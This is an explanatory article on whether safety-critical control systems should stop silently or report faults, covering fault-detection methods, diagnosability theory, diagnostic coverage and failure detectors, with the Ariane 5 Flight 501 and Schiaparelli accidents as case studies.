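# Whether a safety-critical AI should fail silently or explain its state

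## What it means for a machine to fail silently

A safety-critical control system is a machine whose malfunction can injure or kill people, such as the computer that steers a car or the autopilot of an airliner. Its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when it develops a fault. It can stop sending output, carry on without telling anyone, or report what is wrong in as much detail as it can. The best choice depends on what the machine controls and who receives its output. The term "failing silently" makes this harder to discuss because it has two nearly opposite meanings.

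Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers consider silence a good way to fail. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a fail-silent node as a computer that checks itself and either works correctly or stops once it has detected an internal failure. The rest of the system then has to handle only missing output, which is usually much easier than handling wrong output.

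Researchers who study drivers treat silence as a danger. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use "silent failure" for any case in which an automated vehicle fails without explicitly alerting the driver. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, study an especially dangerous kind, in which the car misreads the road but keeps steering and never issues a takeover request. This failure isn't silent in the engineer's sense, because the system keeps producing output, even though the output is wrong.

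The standard vocabulary of dependable computing adds to the confusion by giving "silent failure" the other meaning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a failure in which the system delivers no service at all. The failures that the driving researchers study would be "unsignaled failures" in its terms. It is least confusing to use "fail-silent" for the design property and "silent failure" for a failure that goes unreported, whether or not output continues.

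A unit can easily fail silent, meaning that it stops producing output, without the failure going unnoticed. In ordinary power steering, an electric motor adds its force to the driver's. If the steering computer detects a bad sensor, it cuts the motor and lights a lamp on the dashboard. The system has failed silent, but the driver knows. Even without the lamp, the driver would notice the steering suddenly become heavy. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reject the term "fail-silent" partly because the sudden loss of output from a system that must always be active carries information. They note that an explicit shutdown indication is common in systems that act only rarely. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, usually tells the driver when it has shut down. The driver needs this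 warning because a failed system and a working one seem the same on a dry road.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Suppose one memory cell in a car's steering computer is stuck at the wrong value. This fault lies dormant until the program uses the cell. The computer then holds a wrong figure for the angle of the wheels, which is the error. If the car swerves as a result, that is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. A machine that is going to stop or raise an alarm in time has to do so after the error occurs and before it causes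 a failure.

Whether a problem counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a steering sensor sends a wrong angle, the sensor has failed, but the car so far contains only an error. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification demands but the specification described the needed function badly.

Terms that begin with "fail-" describe what a system does after a fault. *Fail-fast* comes from commercial computing. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), a study of the fault-tolerant machines that Tandem Computers sold, describes a fail-fast program as one that either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. The signal distinguishes it from plain fail-silence, though Gray is inconsistent about this and elsewhere says only that a module "does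 the right thing or stops". Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* requires a related type, the *fail-stop* processor, to halt before other processors can see an erroneous change, and the others must be able to detect the halt. Maarten van Steen makes the same distinction in his lecture slides, *Distributed Systems*, where others can reliably detect a fail-stop crash but clients cannot tell what went wrong after a fail-silent one.

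A *fail-safe* system that detects a fault gives up its function and goes to a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Whether such a state exists depends on what is being controlled, not on how sophisticated the computer is. A train can reach a safe state by stopping on the track, but an airliner at cruising altitude has nowhere to stop.

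A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, but writers disagree about how well it has to work. Stolte and colleagues use the term only for full performance and call anything less "fail-degraded", while others accept a minimal service as enough. The broader sense is more convenient, as long as it is clear which level of service remains.

Stolte and colleagues work through a steering system that shows how these properties stack. In steer-by-wire an electronic system alone sets the angle of the wheels. Two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack, and the torque on the rack is the sum of theirs. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism forces its torque to zero. Motor A has now failed safe, but what has happened to the steering depends entirely on motor B:

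- If motor B alone can supply the full torque the car is supposed to have, the steering is fail-operational.
- If it can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.
- If it cannot supply enough, the steering is fail-unsafe for this fault, however correctly motor A behaved.

Nobody can judge whether a part's silence is safe by looking at the part alone. That judgment also holds only for a stated fault. A car that survives the loss of motor A may not survive the loss of both motors.

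Steering rules that the United Nations (1988) published include a class of equipment in which an energy supply provides all the steering force while the equipment is intact, but the driver can steer by muscle alone after a fault. Switching off the power to such equipment is a tolerable response to a fault because the driver can still steer. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) requires that no failure of a non-mechanical steering component prevent effective steering. It also requires that vehicles with full power steering be able to show the driver a visual warning of failures and defects. Meeting one of these requirements does not satisfy the other.

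If the only steering computer in a driverless car falls silent at speed, there is no driver to steer by muscle power instead. Another machine has to steer, at least until the car reaches the stopped state that the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Regulators can require such a backup. A proposal to amend UN Regulation 79, the 1988 steering rules, would clarify that after a failure of the control transmission (the parts that carry the steering command) the car must still steer as well as the rules require of an intact system. The proposal is listed in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations.

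### How machines detect faults

None of this behaviour is possible unless something detects the fault. Brasileiro and colleagues' node stops after it detects an internal failure, so if it detects nothing, it keeps sending output. Four techniques account for most fault detection.

A built-in test is a routine that equipment runs to check itself and report the result. When the car starts, the steering computer might write a known pattern into memory and read it back, check that each sensor's voltage is within a possible range, and send a brief current through the motor to see whether it responds. Some of these checks can continue while the car drives. The result goes to a warning lamp, another computer or a log. Avižienis and colleagues point out that tests can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss of function.

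A watchdog is a timer that runs independently of the program it guards. The program must restart the timer at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and acts, typically by restarting the computer or forcing its outputs to safe values. Some watchdogs have two stages, so the first can make the outputs safe and leave time to record what happened before the second restarts the computer. A simple watchdog can't detect a program that has gone wrong but still restarts the timer on schedule. Designers therefore often let the program restart the timer only after it has passed a set of internal checks, and how well the watchdog catches such faults then depends on those checks.

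A heartbeat is a regular message to another machine, such as Gray's "I AM ALIVE", and its absence is the alarm. Unlike a watchdog, a heartbeat also tests the link between the two machines, so when it stops, the sender or the cable may have failed, or the message may simply be late. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) state that crashes cannot be detected reliably in an asynchronous system, one with no upper bound on delays. Real control networks do have bounds, or nearly so, and engineers choose how long to wait before treating a missing message as a failure. Shortening the wait reduces the time a failed controller stays in charge but produces more false alarms.

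Comparison uses two or more units that do the same work. If two steering computers calculate the same command and get different answers, both stop, because one must be wrong and the disagreement doesn't identify which. With three, a majority can outvote the odd one and the car keeps steering. LibreTexts' *Wrapping Up Reliability*, a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, lists this kind of replication, fail-fast modules and pair-and-compare as three particularly effective strategies. The units must also be coordinated. The processors in Brasileiro and colleagues' node have to run special protocols to handle messages in the same order, since two healthy computers that receive the same inputs in different orders may well give different answers. Comparison also can't detect a mistake that all the copies share.

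Redundancy also loses much of its benefit when a failure goes unnoticed, as Gray's example of paired discs illustrates. Two discs hold the same data, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so the first failure comes after about 5,000 hours. If someone replaces the failed disc within 24 hours, the chance that the other disc fails in that window is 24 in 10,000, so a double failure happens on average once in about two million hours, or roughly 240 years. (Gray, whose discs were rated above 10,000 hours, put it at over 1,000 years.) If nobody learns of the first failure, the data stay available and nothing looks wrong until the second disc fails too. The average time to losing all the data then falls to 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. The hardware is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a message that prompts a repair.

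Gray's field data suggest that failing fast works when the message gets through. He estimated that more than 2,000 systems had about 50,000 hardware faults over seven months, and that fewer than one in a thousand of these led to a double failure or an interruption of service. But the method suits components that are clearly either working or stopped. Pat Helland argues in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* that cloud computing is straining the method after forty years of dominance, and points to "gray failures", in which a component keeps running badly instead of stopping.

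### What a report can contain, and who receives it

"The machine should report its state" could mean several things. There are at least four levels of report, and the steering system with a failed motor A might give any of them:

| Level of report | What the steering system might send | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| "I am running" | A pulse every few milliseconds | A heartbeat |
| "This is what I can still do" | Steering available at half torque | A check of the remaining functions |
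| "This part has failed" | Motor A, position sensor | A test that can tell the parts apart |
| "This is why" | Water in the connector | A model of which faults cause which symptoms |

A machine can manage one of these levels without the others. The second, a status report, needs no diagnosis, because a computer can measure how much torque is left without identifying why half of it has gone. The first can be true even during a disaster, as with the misperceiving car in Wang and colleagues' study, which is running the whole time.

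Different receivers need different levels. Another machine needs a short, fast message in a fixed format. If motor B is to take up the load, its controller must be notified within a fraction of a second that motor A has stopped, but it can't use the information that there is water in the connector. A driver or operator mainly needs the second level, what still works and therefore what to do now, and needs it where they will notice it. Mole and colleagues observe that a purely visual alert effectively becomes a silent failure when the driver is looking elsewhere. In a driverless car, the message has to go to the driving software, or to a person in a control room who cannot feel that the steering wheel has become heavy.

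The maintainer wants the third and fourth levels and can usually wait for them, provided somebody preserves the evidence. Preserving it can prolong the outage for the other receivers. In Gray's account of a typical large computer outage, the operator spends about five minutes copying the state of the system for later analysis before the restart can begin. That delay is tolerable in a bank's computer room, but a steering computer has to save its evidence some other way or lose it.

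Three questions help identify the repair a particular case needs. The first is whether the machine could detect the fault, which requires only that the fault changed something inside the machine that a check could read. If it could not, the machine needs better sensors or an independent check, and a bigger warning lamp will not help. The second is whether a report left the machine, and at which of the four levels. If the fault was detectable but the machine sent no report, the missing part may be as simple as a wire. The third is whether the receiver could use the report in the time available. If not, the problem is the report's form, timing or destination.

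A self-driving car that misses a pedestrian can't report the error, because it hasn't detected one, but its display can still help the driver catch it. The interfaces that Wang and colleagues tested draw a box on the windscreen around every object the car has detected, a line along its planned path, or both. A driver who sees a pedestrian with no box around them, and the line running straight through them, can tell that the car has missed them.

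## What a self-test can prove

A steering computer that runs its start-up checks and reports no fault uses its own hardware to produce that report. If the hardware is broken, the report may be wrong too. Preparata, Metze and Chien modelled this problem mathematically in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), a University of Illinois report that became a journal paper in 1967. Researchers still use their model, now called the PMC model after their initials.

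### Units that test one another

The model divides a system into units that can test one another. A test returns 0 if the tested unit seems healthy and 1 if it seems faulty. A healthy tester is always right, but a faulty one may return either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests. An observer who knows that at most *t* units are faulty must work out which ones they are from the full set of results, called the *syndrome*.

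Two units cannot determine which of them is faulty, even if only one can be. Suppose A and B test each other and both tests return 1, meaning "faulty". Either A is healthy and right about B, or B is healthy and right about A, and the results don't show which. This is why two steering computers that disagree both have to stop.

A third unit solves the problem. Let A test B, B test C and C test A, with at most one of them faulty. The possible results are:

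| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No set of results fits two rows, so the syndrome always identifies the faulty unit. Suppose the results are 1, 0, 0. If A were faulty, C would be healthy and would have returned 1 for A. If C were faulty, B would be healthy and would have returned 1 for C. The faulty unit must therefore be B. Three 1s fit no row, so at least two units have failed, but the results don't show which ones.

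Identifying up to *t* faulty units takes at least 2*t* + 1 units. To see why, suppose there are only 2*t*, split into a left half and a right half, and every unit on the left is faulty. The healthy units on the right pass one another and fail every unit on the left that they test. The faulty units can return any result, so they may pass one another and fail every unit on the right that they test. The same results could occur if the right half were faulty and the left half healthy, so no observer can tell which half is faulty.

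With one more unit, the healthy units always outnumber the faulty ones. If every unit tests every other, the healthy units form a group of at least *t* + 1 that all pass one another. Every member of any such group must be healthy, because a healthy member would have failed a faulty one, and the group can't be entirely faulty when at most *t* units are faulty. Their results for all the other units are therefore correct.

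Each unit also needs at least *t* testers. With fewer, the unit and all its testers could be faulty without exceeding the limit of *t* faulty units, and the testers' results would then give no information about the unit. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other, and gives the conditions for the general case.

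Five units can be enough to locate two faults, but only if the tests are suitably arranged. Preparata and colleagues put five units in a ring, so that each has one tester. This ring can't always locate both faults, because the second faulty unit may return the same results as a healthy one. It can still locate one of them. Suppose three successive tests give two passes and then a fail. The unit that failed the test must be faulty. If it were healthy, its tester would have to be faulty, and so would the two units before that, which makes three faults, more than the two assumed. Preparata and colleagues give a similar rule for sets of results without this sequence. A mechanic can then replace the faulty unit and run the tests again.

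*The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) gives a condition for when diagnosis is possible. An observer can always tell which of two candidate lists of faulty units is right if and only if some unit on neither list tests a unit on exactly one of them.

A self-test can't meet this condition. The two candidates are "this unit is faulty" and "nothing is faulty", and the only tester is the unit in question. In the model, a self-test that returns 1 would settle the matter, because a healthy unit never returns 1 for itself. A self-test that returns 0 rules out nothing, however often the unit repeats it. (Real self-tests also raise false alarms, so in practice even a 1 falls short of proof.)

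With an independent tester instead of a self-test, a faulty unit is wrongly reported as healthy (a wrong 0) only if the tester is faulty too. The benefit depends on the two faults being independent. If one event can disable both the unit and the tester, a designer can't safely assume at most one fault. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, note that the original system-level diagnosis model relies on a central entity outside the system to read the results. A later model removed that entity by having every healthy unit collect the results and make its own diagnosis. But a person who receives conflicting diagnoses still has to decide which unit to believe.

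### Diagnostic coverage

The PMC result concerns guarantees against worst-case faults. Most real faults are easier to find. A stuck memory cell, for example, usually doesn't interfere with the memory test that detects it. So engineers also measure *diagnostic coverage*, the fraction of faults a self-test detects.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines coverage as the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it could leave the system unable to act when someone needs it. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, explains that one can also read coverage as the probability that the automatic tests will detect a failure that has occurred. Coverage excludes anything found only by a *proof test*, a separate, periodic test meant to reveal the faults the automatic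 tests missed.

Take an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant that has one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Technicians proof-test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Without diagnostics, a failure stays hidden until the next proof test. Since it is about equally likely to occur at any point in the year, it stays hidden for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying 4,380 hours by one failure per million hours gives 0.0044, which is the average probability that the system will fail when the plant needs it. Diagnostics reduce the rate of hidden failures, so the general formula is:

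average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1 − coverage) × dangerous failure rate × half the proof-test interval

| Coverage | Hidden dangerous failures per hour | Average probability of failure on demand | The same, if each repair takes 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% | 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% | 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Raising coverage from zero to 99% reduces the system's failures from about one in 230 demands to about one in 23,000. These figures assume that the system has no backup, its failure rate is constant, and emergencies come at random times. They also assume that the proof test finds every remaining fault and leaves the system as good as new. Both figures are averages over the year, and the probability of failure is about twice as high just before the proof test.

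The third column also leaves out any time the plant is unprotected after a failure is detected. The fuller formula in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* (Lundteigen and Rausand) includes repair time, and the last column applies it to a plant that keeps running during repairs. At 99% coverage, most of the remaining risk then comes from failures the system has already detected, so better self-tests would barely reduce it. Quicker repairs would reduce it more, as would shutting the plant down as soon as a test detects a fault. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) stresses this difference between a fault that triggers an automatic shutdown and one that only raises an alarm, which an operator must respond to.

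### Faults that nobody listed

To calculate a coverage figure, analysts make a table of each component and each way it might fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and mark whether the automatic tests would detect it. *How to calculate proof test coverage*, from the consultancy exida, describes going through every part of a product this way. The analysts then add up the rates to get the coverage. A failure that nobody thought of isn't in the table, so it doesn't affect the figure, however common it is.

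Suppose the table for the shutdown system shows 99% coverage, but the analysts overlooked a kind of failure that occurs at a tenth of the combined rate of the listed failures and that no automatic test detects. The real coverage is 90%, and hidden failures are eleven times as common as the table indicates. If the proof test was designed from the same table, it may miss the failure too, which could then stay hidden for the life of the equipment. Over 15 years, this omission adds about 6.6 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of failure, which is more than the first table gives for a system with no diagnostics.

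Hauge and colleagues give realistic examples of how a test can miss a fault. If technicians test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, they won't discover that the main ports are blocked. A valve may close perfectly in every test and then fail to close against the high pressure of a real emergency, because its actuator is too weak. (One of the two Airbus flights discussed later also involved a built-in test that missed its fault.)

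Many of the missing failures are *systematic*: they come from mistakes in design, installation or operation rather than from wear. Examples include a programming error, a valve fitted the wrong way round and a sensor left switched off after maintenance. IEC 61508 requires numerical estimates mainly for random hardware failures and handles systematic ones through rules for designing and managing the system. Hauge and colleagues find this understandable, because rates of systematic failure vary so much between applications and are hard to predict. But they argue for estimating them anyway, since these failures can contribute more than everything else combined. They also report that manufacturers often predict failure rates a tenth or less of those operators have experienced, partly because the predictions leave out systematic failures and assume too much coverage.

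Their own method makes one adjustment in the other direction, giving credit for failures that staff happen to notice between tests, such as a control panel reading that has stopped changing. They point out that an installation with few or no people on site gets much less of this help. Removing the staff can therefore make a system's failures harder to detect even if its electronics stay the same.

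### Why a silent machine may only be slow

A missing heartbeat is harder to interpret than a test result, especially in an asynchronous system, where delays have no upper bound. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies computers in such a system. However long the receiver waits, it cannot tell whether the sender has crashed or is only slow.

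Fischer and colleagues assume this uncertainty in their model. From this they prove that no protocol can guarantee that a group of such computers will reach a common decision if even one of them might stop without notice. They take the result to show that engineers need models with more realistic assumptions about timing, not that agreement is unachievable in practice.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, responded by allowing the detector to make mistakes. Their *failure detector* keeps a list of machines it suspects have crashed, and can later take a machine off the list. *Completeness* means it eventually suspects every crashed machine, and *accuracy* limits how often it suspects working ones. Even quite weak versions of both properties make agreement possible. In a typical implementation, the receiver suspects any sender whose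 heartbeat is late. If the heartbeat then arrives, the receiver drops the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future.

Duarte and colleagues assume that machines fail only by stopping, so a reply proves that the sender was working when it replied, while a missing reply is only a reason to suspect a failure. In the PMC model, a reply proves much less because a faulty unit can keep sending plausible output. A heartbeat is therefore good evidence that a machine is working only if that machine goes silent when it fails.

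If a car's steering controller sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and one in a million arrives after the timeout, the car will have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving at once will have about 36 an hour. A longer timeout reduces this number, but each extra tenth of a second lets a car with a dead controller travel another 3 metres before the alarm, at 30 metres per second. Whether a false alarm is worse than a late one depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm does little harm if it hands over to a healthy backup motor, but it is dangerous if it stops the car on a motorway.

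A single rate can't describe how good a failure detector is. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) compares two detectors that are both right about a working machine 75% of the time. One makes mistakes four times as often but corrects each one four times as quickly. If every mistake triggers a serious interruption, that detector is much worse. The paper therefore uses three measures: how long it takes to detect a crash, how much time passes between mistakes, and how long a mistake lasts.

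Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the most common kind of timeout, which restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. Suppose the timeout is 150 milliseconds and the controller dies just after sending a heartbeat that takes 500 milliseconds to arrive. The late heartbeat restarts the timer, so the receiver doesn't settle on the conclusion that the controller has crashed until 650 milliseconds after the crash. In the algorithm they propose, the deadline for each heartbeat depends on when the sender was due to send it. If heartbeats are due every 100 milliseconds and the allowance for delay is 150 milliseconds, the receiver always detects the crash within 250 milliseconds, however late the last heartbeat is. The simplest version needs synchronised clocks, but another version doesn't. No algorithm can remove the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms, but theirs gives the highest probability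 of being right at a random moment for a given heartbeat rate and limit on detection time.

Another way to deal with a mistaken suspicion that a machine has crashed is to force it to crash, as does Isis, a system Chandra and Toueg describe. This loses a working machine, but it prevents the original from still sending commands after a backup has taken over.

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

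Since neither self-tests nor timeouts give certainty, the receiver has to treat their results as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how common the fault is to begin with. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a machine is faulty when it runs its self-test. The test detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy machines. Over a million such tests, the results would be:

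| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Healthy | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,980 alarms, only 990 are real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of a fault. The chance is this low, even though the test is "99% accurate", because healthy machines are so common that their false alarms outnumber the real ones. The alarm is still useful, since a fault is about 90 times as likely after an alarm as before it. Whether a 9% chance justifies stopping depends on the consequences of stopping and the harm the fault could do. It also depends on whether people still take the alarm seriously after ten false ones. Experiments discussed later examine this.

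Silence is much stronger evidence. Only 10 of the 989,020 silent machines are faulty, or about 1 in 100,000.

If an independent tester with the same error rates as the self-test also raises an alarm, the chance of a fault rises from 9% to about 91%. Repeating the self-test may add almost no evidence, because if the first alarm was false, whatever caused it could well cause another. This advantage of independent testing is the practical counterpart of the PMC result.

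The figure for silence assumes that an alarm would reach somebody. Suppose the alarm channel is dead 5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the fault, and the receiver can't tell when it is. Of the 1,000 faulty machines, about 60 are now silent: 50 because the channel is dead and roughly 10 because the test missed the fault. About 6 in 100,000 silent machines then have a fault, which is still reassuring, though the risk is six times what it was before. If the channel is always dead, every machine is silent, healthy or not, so silence carries no information and the chance of a fault stays at 1 in 1,000.

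Silence is weaker evidence of health if the same event tends to cause the fault and disable the alarm, as when the machine and its alarm share a power supply. Suppose the alarm channel is still dead in only 5% of healthy machines, but in half of the faulty ones. About 51 in 100,000 silent machines would then be faulty, which is only half the rate before the test.

Standards for industrial machinery set requirements for the diagnostics themselves. According to the chipmaker Analog Devices, ISO 13849 assumes that the diagnostics fail dangerously at no more than half the rate of the safety function they check. IEC 62061 treats the diagnostics as separate functions that must either be as reliable as the safety function or be tested every two years.

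A designer can also send a heartbeat through the alarm channel, so the receiver gets a regular "no fault found" message instead of silence. If the messages keep coming, the channel is working and the chance of a fault goes back to about 1 in 100,000. If they stop, the lack of an alarm is no longer evidence that there is no fault. As with a watchdog, this works only if the heartbeat depends on the program that looks for faults and not on a separate routine.

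## Ariane 5 Flight 501: two units that shut down as specified

A fault message that reaches its destination can still do harm if the receiver mistakes it for something else. This happened on 4 June 1996, on the first flight of Ariane 5, the European Space Agency's new satellite launcher. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded, destroying the four Cluster satellites it carried. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) estimates that the accident cost about $370 million and caused a year's delay. The two units that failed had each detected an error and shut down, as their specification required.

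### From an unneeded function to full nozzle deflection

Ariane 5 calculated its velocity and its attitude (the direction it was pointing) using an inertial reference unit, a set of laser gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The unit sent these figures over a data link to the on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to correct any deviation. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. If the active unit failed, the on-board computer would switch to the standby.

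The units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the accident to their alignment function, which works out before launch which way is down and which way is north. Normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more and assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that controllers who halted the countdown in its last seconds could restart it quickly. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but its designers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its output was meaningless.

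One of those results was the *horizontal bias*, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed below that limit. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The processor raised an *exception*, a signal that an instruction has gone wrong.

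The specification prescribed the same response to every exception. The unit had to indicate the failure on the data link, store the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this first. The active unit, running the same program on the same flight, followed one 72-millisecond data cycle later. (Elsewhere the board gives the gap as about 0.05 seconds.)

The on-board computer now had no working unit to switch to. Some of the data from the active unit was a diagnostic bit pattern, which the computer's program treated as flight data. The computer wrongly calculated that the rocket had swung far off its proper attitude and commanded a large correction.

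| Seconds after the main engine ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit shuts down |
| About 36.8 | The active unit shuts down and sends its diagnostic pattern |
| Just after | The booster nozzles, then the main engine nozzle, swing to their extreme positions |
| About 39 | The rocket, now more than 20 degrees off its direction of travel, breaks up and destroys itself |
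| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped by itself |

### Why stopping seemed right

The oversized number was harmless in itself, since nothing in flight depended on the alignment function. It led to a failure only because the unit responded by shutting down. Lions describes the result as the shutdown of two critical units that were still healthy.

The board attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disabled by a random fault during a flight, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. Shutting down a suspect unit keeps a broken gyroscope from steering the rocket, and it adds little risk because the spare is almost certainly healthy.

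Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the flight will trigger a design fault in the software. Both units contain the fault and are on the same flight, so if one stops, the other does too. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, and adding more identical units would hardly lower it. On Flight 501, the planned trajectory was enough to trigger the fault, so the spare offered no protection.

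Le Lann points out that a hardware circuit with the same limited room for the result would also have lost the rocket. He argues that designers should either prove that a system has no such faults or use units of different designs. He also wants more than two units wherever nobody has specified how a unit behaves when it fails. Outvoting *f* faulty units takes at least 2*f* + 1 units in total, the same number as in Preparata and colleagues' model, though he concedes that extra copies would not have saved Flight 501. Different designs might not have saved it either, because the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and a second team working from it could have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity.

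The shutdown rule also suits a rocket on the ground, where not launching is a safe state. Eachus, in a post to a discussion group on the Ada programming language, claims that the shutdown several times prevented an Ariane 4 from launching with bad hardware. He may be right, though a forum post is weak evidence. After lift-off, the same shutdown leaves the rocket without guidance, and restarting the unit doesn't help because it can't easily recalculate its attitude in flight. So the rule should have changed at lift-off, along with the alignment function.

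### Why nobody protected the conversion

The programmers could have made the conversion safe, for example by adding a check that replaced any value above 32,767 with 32,767. According to Lions, an analysis of the code found seven variables that might overflow, and the programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, and every check takes processing time.

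The remaining three variables, including the horizontal bias, seemed safe because they were either physically limited or had a large margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had tested this reasoning against trajectory data, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The source code contained no direct justification for leaving the three unprotected, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the assumption.

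Jézéquel and Meyer, in *Put it in the contract*, defend the original decision. They argue that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved something can't happen needn't check for it, since a program that checked for everything would never do any useful work. This seems fair to the programmers. But their proof held only for a certain range of velocities, and nobody told the people who reused the unit about that condition. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. The unit couldn't have reported this limit itself, because nothing inside it was wrong until the number overflowed.

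The project team originally planned to include real inertial units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The team reasoned that the units were already qualified, that artificial test signals would be too imprecise for the navigation software, and that only a model could simulate failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky. It concluded that feeding a real unit simulated accelerations from Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have revealed the fault.

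### Best-effort data and its dangers

The board's third recommendation was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". On Flight 501 that data would probably have been excellent, because the fault lay in a function that nobody needed and the rocket was flying normally on the units' data until the shutdown. The board also recommended confining exceptions to the task in which they occur. That too would have kept the data coming, by stopping the alignment function and leaving the attitude calculation running.

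The recommendation is dangerous, though, if applied to every sensor and every fault. In October 2016 Schiaparelli, a European test lander, was descending towards Mars when its parachute opened and the lander began to rotate faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit flagged the problem, but the navigation software kept using the highest rate the unit could measure, and its estimate of the lander's attitude ended up about 165 degrees wrong. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the computer combined this estimate with radar measurements and calculated that the lander was below ground level. It released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at an estimated 540 kilometres per hour.

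Both accidents began with a number outside its expected range. Capping the horizontal bias at its maximum would have done no harm on Ariane 5, because nothing in flight used it. Schiaparelli's software effectively capped the rotation rate, which was disastrous because the attitude estimate depended on that rate. A general instruction to keep sending data would apply equally to both cases.

It would be safer for the unit to keep sending data marked as degraded and let the on-board computer decide how to respond, because the computer can detect whether a healthy spare remains. If a gyroscope breaks in one unit, the computer can switch to the other, just as it would under fail-silence. If both units report faults, it can use the degraded data, which is usually better than none. On Flight 501, the active unit shut down under a rule that applied whether or not the standby was still working.

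Marking data has limits too. Schiaparelli's software received a warning and still handled the data badly. A unit with a damaged processor may also mark wrong data as valid, a problem that recurs in the Airbus cases below. If a unit can't be trusted to judge its own output, shutting it down is still better, provided something else can take over.

ESA mostly followed the board's recommendations. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the alignment function would no longer run after lift-off and that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor. According to De Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5* (ESA *Bulletin*, February 1997), if a processor stops anyway, the unit's output freezes at the last valid values. This should work well for the fraction of a second it takes to switch units. If both units have stopped, the on-board computer steers by an attitude reading that no longer changes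 when the rocket turns. Freezing the output would avoid the sudden swing of Flight 501, but probably not the loss of the rocket. Unless something marks the values as frozen, they also look like those of a working unit.

ESA also made more use of the safe state on the ground by extending the period in which an equipment fault could automatically stop the countdown. The limit moved from 3 seconds before the ignition command to 7 seconds after it, while the main engine was starting up.

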